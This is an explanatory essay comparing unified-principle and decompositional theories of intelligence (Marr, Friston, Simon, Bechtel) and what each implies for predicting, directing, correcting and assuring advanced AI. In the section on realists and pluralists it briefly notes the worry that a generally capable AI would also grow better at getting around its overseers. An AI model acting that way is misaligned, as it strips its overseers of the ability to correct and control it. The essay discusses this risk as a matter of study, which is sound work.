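# Is intelligence one principle or many parts? What the answer means for controlling advanced AI

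## What is the dispute, and what would it mean to control an AI system?

Researchers disagree about what kind of theory will explain intelligence. Some expect a few principles to explain perception, learning and action, roughly as gravitation explains both the orbit of the Moon and the fall of a stone. Others expect only useful ways of dividing the subject into levels, separate abilities, or mechanisms that researchers must work out one at a time. The argument is old in psychology and neuroscience. It now extends to artificial intelligence, where people build systems they do not fully understand and want to know what kind of understanding would let them keep control.

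A Substack note of May 2026, *Marr versus Friston is a fight neuroscience never settled*, connects the question of whether intelligence has one principle to the question of controlling AI. It contrasts David Marr, who divides first and unifies later, with Karl Friston, who does the reverse, and says that neuroscience never chose between them and AI has inherited the choice. It then claims, without giving an argument: "A unifying-principle world is more controllable. A useful-decompositions world is not." Ganguli (2026) expresses a similar hope more carefully in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, which starts from the complaint that we hardly understand how AI works and calls for a unified science of brains and artificial networks that would both explain intelligence and improve it.

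### Marr and Friston

David Marr, a theorist of vision, held that we have to ask several different questions about the same brain: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical form it takes. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) set out this scheme in four levels, and Marr's 1982 book has the three that most people now cite.

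Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed the free energy principle, which describes any system that persists as minimising a bound on the surprise of its sensory states. Surprise here means how improbable those states are for a system of that kind. In *The free-energy principle* (2010), he reviewed several major theories of the brain and argued that they all describe the brain as optimising the same quantity, under names such as expected reward and prediction error.

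The note's claim that the two frameworks are incompatible rests partly on a misreading. In 1976 Marr and Poggio called the levels "nearly independent", not independent, and added that the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms. More importantly, Friston's principle can answer one of Marr's questions. *How general are Marr's levels of analysis?* (Jurjako, 2025) puts free-energy minimisation at the level of what the mind does and why, models of how a brain updates its beliefs at the level of procedure, and populations of neurons at the physical level. Similarly, Fink and Zednik observe in *Meeting in the Dark Room* that many theorists of predictive coding, the theory that the brain works by passing along the errors in its own predictions, answer all three of Marr's questions at once.

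This shows only that a person can accept the free energy principle and still use Marr's scheme, not that the principle is true. The two camps still disagree about where to begin, and about whether one answer to "what does it compute?" is enough for the whole mind or whether vision, speech and planning each need their own. The camps also overlap. Poggio, Marr's co-author in 1976, is now looking for principles himself. His *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) treats deep learning as a natural phenomenon to be explained by underlying principles, as physics explains why the Sun produces energy.

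### What "one principle" and "decomposition" can mean

A good deal of the dispute comes from people using the same words for different claims. "Intelligence has one principle" can mean at least four things:

- One objective. Everything the system does serves to make a single quantity larger or smaller. Friston's proposal is of this sort.
- One ideal way of reasoning. There is a best method of learning from evidence and choosing actions, and minds come closer to it as they become more capable. The usual example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an optimal agent.
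- One measurable ability. People, animals and machines have more or less of some single capacity, and a good enough test would put a number on it. In human testing the nearest thing is the general factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in scores across different tests.
- One learned internal structure. Systems that learn end up with much the same machinery inside, wherever their makers started, so that a researcher who has understood one of them is well on the way to understanding the rest.

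It is possible to accept one of these claims and reject another. Someone might accept that every brain minimises free energy and still deny that a crow and a chess master belong on one scale, since a shared objective does not provide a way to compare two animals that pursue it in different surroundings. A single measurable ability could also exist without any common machinery. For example, all cars can be ranked by top speed, though a diesel engine and an electric motor have little in common.

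Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that general intelligence exists and comes in degrees. They define it as being able to use information to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of surroundings, which is close to the definition that believers in a universal scale use. But they deny that it is a unified capacity or that any single number captures it. To build such a score, they argue, someone would have to list the types of task, decide how much each one counts, measure the system on all of them and combine the results, perhaps with a penalty for gross incompetence at something important. One measure, Model X, might give the system a 3.56, while Model Y, about as plausible a measure of general intelligence, gives a very different figure, and nothing settles which is right.

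The strength of this argument depends on how closely performance on different tasks is correlated. If the correlation were very high, most choices of weights would produce nearly the same ranking, and the arbitrariness of the choice would hardly matter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that a real, measurable capacity underlying performance in many domains would partly rescue the scale, but they doubt that one exists. They expect AI in particular to combine superhuman results in some areas with mistakes that few people would make.

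"Decomposition" is also ambiguous, but two meanings cover most uses here. The first is dividing a description of a system into levels of analysis. For a pocket calculator, these are what it computes (sums), the procedure it uses (adding digits and carrying), and its physical form (transistors on a chip). Each level describes the whole calculator. The second is dividing the system itself into working parts that affect one another, such as the calculator's keypad, chip, battery and display.

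The difference between parts and levels matters a lot for control. An engineer can replace a part, test it on its own, or put a switch between it and its neighbour. Nobody can do that to a level, because a level is a way of asking about the machine, not a piece of it. The Substack note starts from Marr's levels, but the examples it gives of his tradition are parts and mechanisms: the transformer (the network design behind most language models), the routing of work among specialised sub-networks, and reasoning loops. So "a useful-decompositions world" could mean one in which researchers have only Marr-style questions to ask, or one in which AI systems are made of components that people can inspect and swap. These two worlds are unlikely to be equally hard to control.

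### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, by Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) of the University of Copenhagen, is the fullest attempt to say what the two sides believe about AI. It appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, in a special track on AI alignment.

Intelligence realism, on their definition, is the view that a single, universal computational process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that science can discover this process, and that systems can be ranked by how well they approximate it. Pluralists reject all three claims. They hold that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, that each process makes sense only in the setting where it developed, and that comparing the intelligence of two very different systems is either impossible or meaningless.

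The pluralists' best example is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled. This method would do badly in a forest, where an animal that steers by landmarks would do better. A pluralist concludes that no navigator is best overall, because each is suited to particular places. A realist can reply that both animals are solving one abstract problem, finding a path under uncertainty, by different means. The pluralist answers that the scientist has imposed "the path-planning problem" on two animals that share no such problem. More data about ants will not do much to settle this disagreement, since both sides already agree on what the ants do.

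Few researchers declare themselves on any of this, so Oldenburg and colleagues offer a table of signs by which to place them. Four of its eight rows, in paraphrase:

| | Realist | Mixed | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing systems | Ranks systems, and even species, as more or less intelligent | Says which one is better at a given task | Regards such comparisons as a category error |
| Scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with size, data and computing power) | Evidence of convergence on general intelligence | Real progress, with gaps | Optimisation for particular benchmarks |
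| Failures | Engineering problems, which more scale or data may fix | Some lie in the architecture, some are fundamental | Fundamental mismatches, differences in kind |
| Risk | General AI, and universal principles for aligning it | Both existential and near-term risks | Near-term risks tied to a context |

The middle column is there because a researcher can accept one of the three claims without accepting the others. A researcher may think that intelligence is one process and yet test each domain separately, because no universal test is currently workable. Another may think that there are many intelligences and still break each one down into algorithms. Oldenburg and colleagues also admit that "realism", as they define it, combines two separable ideas, that intelligence is real and that it is one thing. Their definition also includes both an ideal way of reasoning and a measurable ability,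 which is why Chilson and Schwitzgebel fit neither column well.

The paper is a conceptual analysis. The three researchers did not survey anyone or count how often the signs in their table occur together in published work. They infer beliefs from methods, which is risky because people choose methods for many reasons (a company may build one large general model because that is what sells). Their main example of two camps reading the same data differently compares a realist paper from 2023, which found an early, incomplete form of general intelligence in GPT-4, with a pluralist essay that Melanie Mitchell wrote in 2021, two years before GPT-4 came out. She may well have read GPT-4 differently, but the essay is not evidence of that. The scheme provides a useful vocabulary, but its description of what AI researchers think is a hypothesis.

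Oldenburg and colleagues argue that realists worry most about a superintelligent agent with general abilities and coherent goals of its own. Realists therefore favour remedies meant to work everywhere: models of human preferences that hold across domains, techniques that reveal the optimisation process inside a network, and guarantees of good behaviour in any setting. In policy, they lean towards licensing by general capability and international standards. Pluralists focus on the harms particular systems cause in particular settings, such as bias in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation. They favour separate safety measures for medicine, driving or education, and rules that vary with the application. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the EU AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach, but the example is imperfect because the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models also deals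 with loss of control.

This fits rather awkwardly with the Substack note. If the Copenhagen account is right, the people who believe in one universal process are the ones who expect control to become harder as capabilities grow, because a system that improves at that process improves at everything, including getting around its overseers. They have one remedy to look for and one very large danger to face. Pluralists have a different problem, which the paper raises but does not solve. If no common measure applies to an unfamiliar system, it is hard to see how anyone would find out that it was becoming dangerous.

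### Four things people want from control

Controllability is the degree to which people can bring a system to the behaviour they choose, keep it there and correct it. Engineers also use the term in a stricter, mathematical sense, to describe which states of a system its inputs can reach. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. A well-aligned system that nobody could switch off would be uncontrollable, though it might do no harm. A system with bad aims might still be controllable, at least for a while, if its restraints were good enough.

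People who ask for control usually want some mixture of four things. They want to predict what the system will do, including in new situations. They want to direct it, so that a change in its instructions, training or design produces the intended change and little else. They want to be able to correct it, which means noticing that something has gone wrong, stopping it, and making a repair that lasts. And they want grounds for assurance, before anyone relies on the system, that certain things will not happen. A clean record in testing provides some grounds, but weak ones if real use differs from the tests.

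Official documents separate these aims in much the same way. A technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems from the standards body ISO (2024) separately covers whether people can observe the system's state, how the system moves between states, and the resources needed to hand over control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists prediction under risk assessment, separate from specification (deciding what the system is for) and verification (checking that it works as specified).

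A system can offer one of the four without the others. Astronomers can predict eclipses to the second but cannot change them. A weak chess player can direct a strong program to win but cannot predict its moves, since that would require playing as well as the program does. An office that restores yesterday's files after a bad software update has corrected the fault but has no assurance about the next update. A company might have a proof that a program never sends data off the machine and still find that the program does its job badly.

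A developer may achieve even a single aim of control, such as prediction, only in part. They may forecast fairly well how a model's average score will rise with more computing power, but have little idea which particular request it will get wrong. Correction depends on what the system is doing as well as on how its makers built it. A person can fix a bad email draft before sending it, but a bank transfer may go through before anyone can correct it.

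A unifying principle could therefore make AI systems more controllable for one aim but not for another, probably depending on which kind of principle exists. If there is one measurable ability, a developer could use a few test scores to forecast how a model will do on tasks nobody has tried. That would improve prediction, but it would not help her turn the model away from a harmful task it is good at. If separately trained networks share one internal structure, a repair that works in one might also work in another, which would help with correction. A single objective would help people direct a system if they could choose what it rewards in practice, but proving that the objective exists would not give them that choice.

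## What is explained by dividing a mind into levels and parts?

In *Vision* (1982), Marr explained his levels by asking what a person would have to know to understand a supermarket cash register.

The most abstract part of the answer is what the register does and why. It adds. It adds instead of multiplying because of what shoppers and shopkeepers regard as a correct bill, which Marr put into four conditions:

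- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with a loaf costs the same as buying the loaf.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
- Splitting the goods into two piles, and paying for each pile separately, does not affect it either.
- A customer who buys something and then returns it for a refund has spent nothing.

Addition satisfies all four conditions, but so do some other operations. For example, a shop could cube each price, add the cubes and charge the cube root of the result, so that two loaves at £1 each would cost about £1.26. Marr therefore slightly overstated his case when he called it a theorem that the conditions define addition, so that anyone who accepts them knows why the register adds. To rule out the shop's cube rule, we need a further fact about shops, that two identical loaves cost twice as much as one. Marr was still right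 that the reason for the computation lies in the register's surroundings, but finding the right facts about those surroundings is harder than his example makes it look.

Someone also has to choose a way of writing numbers and a procedure for adding them. These choices depend on each other, because carrying digits from column to column works in Arabic or binary numerals but not in Roman ones. The procedure also needs a physical device, and very different devices can use the same procedure. A child adding with pencil and paper may follow the same steps as the cash register's circuits.

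The scheme helps a researcher see what kind of explanation a puzzle needs. The afterimage that follows a glance at a light bulb is explained mainly by the physical mechanisms of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. The brain presumably contains a network with two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation of the flipping that left out the fact that the drawing fits two solid cubes equally well.

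Dividing a mind into levels also lets a researcher be wrong about one level without losing the rest. In 1976 Marr and Poggio proposed a procedure by which the brain might judge depth from the two eyes' images. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it, and in 1979 they published another that fitted the evidence better. Their account of what depth vision computes stayed the same. By contrast, Marr complained at the end of *Vision* that nobody behind the early networks for depth vision had stated the problem precisely, and that almost all of those networks computed the wrong thing.

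### Four levels, then three, then five

Marr varied the number of levels, evidently for convenience. The 1976 memo by Marr and Poggio lists four: the nature of the computation, the algorithms that carry it out, the commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms, and the realisation of those mechanisms in hardware. By 1982 the list no longer included the commitment to mechanisms. Marr's *Representing Visual Information* mentions only two levels, the computational theory and the algorithm. The common account that Marr proposed three independent levels, which seems to imply that a psychologist can ignore neurons, is not quite right about either the number or the independence.

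The levels are not fully independent. The memo already said that the available mechanisms can influence the choice of algorithm, and in the book Marr calls the levels "coupled, but only loosely". He explains that hardware matters because extensive wiring is easier in a brain, where nerve fibres grow one by one in three dimensions, than in a conventional computer, where the wires mostly lie flat. A procedure that needs many simultaneous connections therefore suits a brain better than a chip.

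Thirty years later, Marr's co-author Poggio thought that readers had taken the separation between levels too far. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) traces the scheme to a 1976 study of the fly that he published with Werner Reichardt, which distinguished circuits, algorithms and the behaviour of the whole animal. Poggio agrees with Marr's insistence on replacing behaviour with computation, but wants to restore advice that was lost in the change. He and Reichardt had argued that scientists must study a nervous system at all levels at once, because results at a higher level suggest which experiments to do at lower levels.

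Poggio also added two levels above computation, one for learning and development and one for evolution. He argued that if we know how a system learns to recognise objects, we can build a machine that recognises them even if we don't understand the procedure it ends up using. He printed objections from two colleagues in the same paper. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning is not a further level, since it has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms. Joel Leibo could not see how anyone would completely describe a complex system at the level of "learning" or "evolution".

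Leibo's objection seems correct if a level is a way of describing the whole system, since someone can know a great deal about how a machine acquired its abilities and very little about what it now does. But Poggio's practical point has held up well, and better than the paper's remark that deep learning networks were "likely to be just a distraction". He was repeating Marr's complaint that theories of neural networks did not specify which functions the networks should implement and why. Engineers went on to build very capable networks without settling that question.

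### What each level adds

In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) defend Marr's original three levels against critics who would merge or drop some of them. Their best example is eye movement. The brain has signals for how fast the eyes should move, but to hold the eyes in place it needs a signal for where they should be. A network in the brainstem converts velocity into position by integration, adding up the velocity over time.

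The network integrates, rather than multiplying or doing something else, because the position of a real eye is the integral of its velocity. The network's calculation has the same form as this physical relation, which nobody could learn by looking only at the network. Theorists used the relation to identify the calculation. They knew that velocity signals went in and position signals came out, and quickly inferred that the network had to integrate. Bechtel and Shagrir add that Marr was too optimistic about this method, since the relevant facts about the environment are often much less obvious.

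The level of procedure describes designs that work in different materials. For example, two components that suppress each other form a switch over a wide range of settings. The switch needs a strong input to turn on, then stays on until the input falls far below the level that turned it on. Biologists find this design in the networks that regulate genes. The explanation does not depend on which molecules play the two roles, so a complete list of the molecules would not explain how the switch works.

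The physical level matters because only some sets of components can carry out a given design, and because many details of behaviour come from the components themselves. Findings at each level also narrow the possible explanations at the others. The information available in the environment limits which procedures a mind could use, and the speed and wiring of real neurons rule out some procedures that would work in theory.

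All of this assumes that the researcher can say what the task is. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez doubts that this is possible outside specialised systems such as early vision. Planning a career, for example, draws on almost everything a person knows, and the function it computes is hard to write down. Jurjako replies that cognitive science already has models that fit Marr's scheme for some general capacities, and that the free energy principle supplies a task for the mind as a whole. The second point depends on how sound the principle is.

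### From tasks to parts

In October 1973 Marr heard a lecture at MIT by Elizabeth Warrington about patients with damage to the parietal lobe on one side of the brain. Those with damage on the right could recognise a water pail seen from the side and knew what it was for, but when they saw the same pail from above, they vehemently denied that it could be a pail. Patients with damage on the left had often lost their language and could not name the pail or say what it was for, but they could show that they understood its shape, even from odd angles. Marr concluded that the brain stores an object's shape and its use in different places.

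This is a claim about parts, not about levels of analysis. In *Discovering complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how biologists arrive at such claims. They found that philosophers' standard model of explanation, in which a scientist derives the event being explained from general laws, did not fit their cases from the life sciences at all. The biologists were looking for mechanisms, and they did so in two steps, which Bechtel and Richardson call decomposition and localisation. Decomposition means working out the smaller tasks that together make up what the system does, and localisation means finding the physical component that performs each task.

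Researchers often start with a guess that is too simple. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) gives the example of research on language. In 1861 Paul Broca assigned articulate speech to one area at the front of the brain. Carl Wernicke (1874) divided language into several tasks and placed them in different areas. In other systems, researchers later found feedback, in which components affect each other. A 1991 map of the macaque monkey's visual system has 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all that are possible. The regions still appear to do different jobs, with some dealing with colour and others with shape or movement.

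Ylikoski argues in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* that early guesses about which brain area performs which task are useful, and that critics who compare brain mapping with phrenology miss this. A researcher who successfully assigns speech to one area learns where it happens but not how. When the assignment fails, she can ask why, and she often finds that what she took for one task is several.

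The contrast between Warrington's groups does not establish two separate pathways, because computer scientists have shown that damaging a single artificial network in different ways can produce similar contrasts. Bechtel accepts this but notes that the networks produce the contrast because their different regions do different work. Marr's inference was therefore sound if it meant only that the brain divides the labour somehow.

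The other caution is that the parts may not match the tasks an outsider would list. James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, a spinning spindle throws two hinged arms outwards, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve. An engineer writing a program for the same job would probably have it measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate a correction. No part of the governor makes that comparison, but it still has distinct parts, and an explanation of how it works has to include what the arms and the valve do.

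### Near-decomposability

Ylikoski points out that the whole strategy relies on an assumption from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. In 1962 Simon called systems nearly decomposable if their parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room soon reach the same temperature, but the rooms take days to even out.

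A small version shows how this works. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each, at temperatures A₁ and A₂ in one room and B₁ and B₂ in the other. Heat passes between cubicles in the same room at a rate of 1 per hour, and between each cubicle and each of the two in the other room at a rate of 0.01. Then

dA₁/dt = (A₂ − A₁) + 0.01(B₁ − A₁) + 0.01(B₂ − A₁)

and the other three equations have the same form. Subtracting the equation for A₂ from the one for A₁ removes B₁ and B₂ altogether:

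d(A₁ − A₂)/dt = −2.02(A₁ − A₂)

Averaging within each room, and writing A and B for the two averages, gives

d(A − B)/dt = −0.04(A − B)

So the difference inside a room decays about fifty times as fast as the difference between rooms. For example, the first room's cubicles might start at 30 and 20 degrees, and the second's at 16 and 14. After two hours, the 10-degree gap inside the first room has shrunk to about 0.18 degrees, while the gap between the two rooms' averages, which also started at 10 degrees, is still 9.2. The gap between the averages takes 100 hours to shrink to 0.18.

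Someone who didn't know about the second room would predict that the first one settles at 25 degrees. After two hours this is nearly right, since the true average is 24.6, but after 100 hours it is wrong by almost five degrees. To do better, she needs the average temperature of the second room, but not the temperature of each cubicle. Simon argued that in nearly decomposable systems generally, each group behaves almost as if it were alone over short times, and depends on the others only in aggregate over long times.

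The advantage disappears as the links between rooms get stronger. At a cross-room rate of 0.5, differences inside a room decay at a rate of 3 and the difference between room averages decays at a rate of 2. At a cross-room rate of 1, both decay at a rate of 4, so there is no longer any reason to group the cubicles by room.

Simon thought that nature contains many nearly decomposable systems, partly because complex things evolve faster from stable smaller ones. He also considered that we may find such systems everywhere because they are the ones we can understand, and his examples do not rule this out.

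The arithmetic above also depends on the equations being linear, so that a small push has a small effect. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that Simon's 1962 account leaves out non-linear causes, and that in a chaotic system a tiny initial difference can become large. If something in the first room doubled any disturbance every hour, an influence of 0.01 from next door would exceed 1 within seven hours. Nobody could then study the first room in isolation for long, even though the link between the rooms would be as weak as before.

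### Neuroscience tried on a microprocessor

Even if a brain is nearly decomposable, researchers still have to find the groups. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience can find them by applying those methods to a chip whose organisation engineers already know. The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a closely related version, the Atari games console. A separate team had photographed the silicon and built a simulation that tracks all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

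Any textbook on computer design explains how a chip runs a program. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded instruction switches on the circuits needed, for example, to add the contents of two small stores called registers. Then the chip fetches the next instruction. The adding circuit is made of one-digit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

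Jonas and Kording first removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist studies the effects of damage, and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. A few of these looked like "Donkey Kong transistors", but no transistor is specific to a game. They belong to simple circuits such as adders, and presumably only one game needed a particular circuit at start-up.

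They then recorded the chip at work and analysed the recordings in several standard ways.

| Method | Result | What the engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong "tuning" in a small number of transistors | The five they examined have no direct connection with pixel brightness |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products and reveal little about the flow of information |
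| Testing whether one region's past helps to forecast another's activity | Some true links, such as registers affecting the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator also affects the registers, and the test missed this in Pitfall |
| Summarising all 3,510 transistors with six signals | Matches to the chip's clock and to its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they do not explain how the chip processes anything |

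Few of these measurements were wrong, but none helped to identify the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions, and some were misleading about it. The complete wiring diagram was needed for the simulation, but it did not help much either. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several "types", although the chip physically has only one.

Defenders of the methods have a good reply, and Jonas and Kording offer much of it themselves. Three video games are a poor set of experiments. If the chip had performed the same sum at every step, removing transistors would have identified the ones that do addition. Methods that look for structure at several scales might do better than ones that treat 3,510 transistors as a single list. A researcher who understood binary numbers and already suspected that the chip contained an adder could isolate a small region, control its inputs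 and check its outputs. This approach is close to Marr's advice to work out the task before studying the mechanism.

Jonas and Kording question how far this would work for a brain. Experimenters can rarely find a behaviour that uses only one kind of computation. There are also so many possible hypotheses that, if the brain is not simple, guessing and testing may never find the right one. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that an electrical engineer might well be satisfied with describing a chip module by module and then consulting the wiring diagram, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has that kind of hierarchy.

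The chip divides extremely well into parts, which is how its designers built it and how students learn it, even though the experiment is sometimes taken as evidence against dividing systems this way. The experiment failed to recover the parts from measurements without a good idea of what they were for. Jonas and Kording mention that researchers face the same problem with artificial neural networks, which they can record and damage as freely as the simulated chip. An engineer who builds a system from separate modules avoids the problem, at least at the start, because she decides where the divisions go.

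### Where dividing works and where it fails

Dividing a mind into parts works well for the housefly. According to Marr, about five separate, inflexible and very fast systems control its flight. One lands the fly when the view ahead expands quickly enough, turning it upside down if the surface is above it, and cuts the power to its wings when its feet touch. Another steers it towards small moving objects, with settings suited to a second fly a few inches away. This explains the fly's mistakes as well as its successes. It will chase a falling leaf, or even a distant elephant, because the steering system does not identify the object. Because the parts are so separate and their tasks so narrow, a researcher who understands each part can predict most of what the fly will do, even in untested situations.

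Decomposition works less well when one part has strong links to nearly all the others. Simon met this problem in economics. The flows of goods between industries form a nearly decomposable system, except that households buy from almost every industry, so he had to treat consumption as a special case. Decomposition also works less well when damage to one part changes what the others do, as sometimes happens in the brain. An experimenter who removes a brain region then sees how the rest of the brain works without it, which may reveal little about what the region used to do. Sometimes researchers choose the wrong system to decompose. Ylikoski quotes a suggestion that "the visual system" may be a loose collection of separate devices, few of which help produce the picture of the world that we consciously see.

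Some philosophers think that the failures go deeper. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that neuroscience already contains good explanations that neither divide the system into tasks nor assign the tasks to places. Bechtel answers such critics that components can interact heavily and still do different jobs, as the visual regions of the macaque apparently do. He recommends using the mathematics of whole-system dynamics alongside decomposition to work out how the components behave together. Ylikoski argues that the extreme view, that the brain has no functional parts, is false, and that nobody knows how to study a system without such parts. Evidence from brain damage supports his first claim. His second gives researchers a good reason to look for parts first, but it does not make the parts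 more likely to exist, particularly for abilities such as planning that draw on most of what a person knows.

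## Can one principle explain perception, action and learning?

A researcher who doubts that a mind divides neatly into parts can look for one principle from which many of its abilities follow. Some philosophers think that all scientific explanation works this way. Friedman (1974) used the kinetic theory of gases as an example. Physicists once had to accept three separate facts about gases: how their pressure, volume and temperature vary together, how fast they diffuse, and how much heat it takes to warm them. Physicists can now derive all three by treating a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. The same laws account for the orbits of the planets and the fall of a stone. Friedman concluded that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation, even if the remaining facts are as strange as those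 of quantum mechanics.

This requires a way of counting facts. Otherwise, anyone could join the law of diffusion to the law of falling bodies with an "and" and call the result one law. Friedman therefore counted claims as separate if people could have separate grounds for accepting them. Evidence about how fast gases diffuse does not show how fast stones fall, so the joined law still counts as two.

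This definition had technical faults, and in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) Kitcher instead counted patterns of argument, an approach he explained at length in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). A pattern is an argument with blanks in it and rules for filling them. One step might be "organisms with two copies of gene variant A develop trait B", where a biologist can fill in A and B for sickle-cell anaemia and then for other inherited conditions. A set of explanations is better unified if it yields more conclusions from fewer patterns. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that their rules tightly limit what may go into the blanks. Without this requirement, the best pattern would be "P, therefore P", because it yields every known fact, even though it explains none of them.

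Even a well-unified theory may not show what causes what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives an example from astronomy. Using Newton's laws, an astronomer can work out next year's positions of the planets from their present positions and speeds, but she can just as easily work out the present positions from next year's positions and speeds. The two sets of derivations are equally unified, yet most people think only the forward ones explain anything.

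### How free energy works

Friston's free energy principle is an ambitious attempt to explain the brain from one principle, much as mechanics explained the behavior of gases. His 2010 review starts from the observation that living things keep themselves in a small range of the states they could be in. A fish, for example, is nearly always in water. Friston measures the surprise of an observation *o* as −ln p(*o*). Being in air has high surprise for a fish but low surprise for a cat. To survive, a creature has to keep its average surprise low over the long run.

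A brain cannot calculate surprise directly, because it would have to work through every possible cause of its sensations. Friston's solution uses two sets of probabilities. The generative model, p(*o*, *s*), gives the probability of each observation occurring together with each hidden cause *s*. The recognition density, q(*s*), gives the current probabilities of the causes, and Friston proposes that the activity of neurons and the strength of their connections encode it. Writers on the subject call q(*s*) a belief, though nobody need be aware of it. In roughly the notation of *Constructed Reality, Contested Priors* (2026), free energy is

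F = KL[q(*s*) ‖ p(*s* | *o*)] − ln p(*o*)

The last part, −ln p(*o*), is the surprise. The KL part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief is from the exact posterior, p(*s* | *o*). The exact posterior is what a perfect reasoner with the same model would believe after the observation. The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprise. A brain that lowers its free energy therefore lowers an upper bound on its surprise.

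This formula still contains the exact posterior, which is as hard to calculate as the surprise. But the same quantity can also take the form

F = Σ q(*s*) ln [q(*s*) / p(*o*, *s*)]

where the sum runs over the possible causes. This version depends only on the belief and the model, which is why free energy is useful when surprise itself is out of reach.

For example, suppose that a woodlouse has a sensor that reads "moist" with probability 0.8 on damp ground and 0.2 on dry ground, and that in its model the two kinds of ground are equally likely. The sensor reads moist. The probability of that reading was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the surprise is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. By Bayes' rule, the exact probability that the ground is damp is now 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The free energy depends on what the woodlouse believes:

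| Believed probability of damp ground | Divergence | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.95 | 0.094 | 0.693 | 0.787 |

In Friston's account, perception is the change in confidence from 0.5 to 0.8. Increasing confidence further, to 0.95, raises free energy again because the evidence does not justify that much confidence.

The woodlouse cannot bring free energy below 0.693 by changing its belief, since the belief does not affect how improbable the reading was. To lower it further, the woodlouse has to act so that it gets a different reading. Moving would not help in this model, because a dry reading also has a probability of 0.5. But suppose evolution has given the woodlouse a model in which the ground is damp nine times out of ten. A moist reading then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and a surprise of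 0.301, while a dry reading has a probability of 0.26 and a surprise of 1.347. If the woodlouse gets a dry reading and walks until its sensor reads moist, its surprise falls by more than 1.

Friston therefore does not need a separate quantity for what the animal wants. The woodlouse expects to be somewhere damp, and it acts to make that true. He suggests that natural selection sets these built-in expectations, or priors, so that an animal expects the states in which animals like it survive.

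Learning works the same way but more slowly. Brain activity tracks what is happening now, while the strengths of connections between neurons capture lasting regularities, such as the fact that dropped objects fall. Changing these connections to reduce free energy improves the model for next time.

### Six theories under one heading

Friston argued that many existing theories of the brain describe parts of this process.

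| Theory | What the brain does, according to its supporters | Friston's link to free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian brain and predictive coding | Predicts its sensations and corrects the predictions when they fail | If beliefs follow a bell curve, lowering free energy means reducing prediction errors |
| Efficient coding | Captures as much sensory information as it can, as economically as it can | A special case that ignores uncertainty and action |
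| Cell assemblies | Strengthens connections between neurons that fire together | Changing connections to lower free energy gives a learning rule of this kind |
| Biased competition | Attends to some signals at the expense of others | Attention gives more weight to prediction errors that are likely to be reliable |
| Neural Darwinism | Keeps the groups of neurons that lead to valuable states | Valuable states are the ones that a creature of that kind expects to be in |
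| Reinforcement learning and optimal control | Chooses actions that bring the most reward in the long run | Free energy is a ceiling on expected cost, given an assumption about the best way of acting |

He also reported some simulations. An artificial bird took about 600 milliseconds to identify which of three songs it was hearing. A jointed arm reached for a target because its model included an expectation that its finger would be drawn there. A car with an engine too weak to climb a hill first backed up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The simulations show that the equations can produce sensible behaviour, but they are not evidence that brains use those equations.

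Friston admitted he had contrived the review to highlight what the theories have in common. If the principle's main contribution was to integrate established theories, he wrote, the future probably held "not a lot" for it. He hoped it would also help settle disputes, such as whether the brain chemical dopamine signals surprise or errors in predicting reward.

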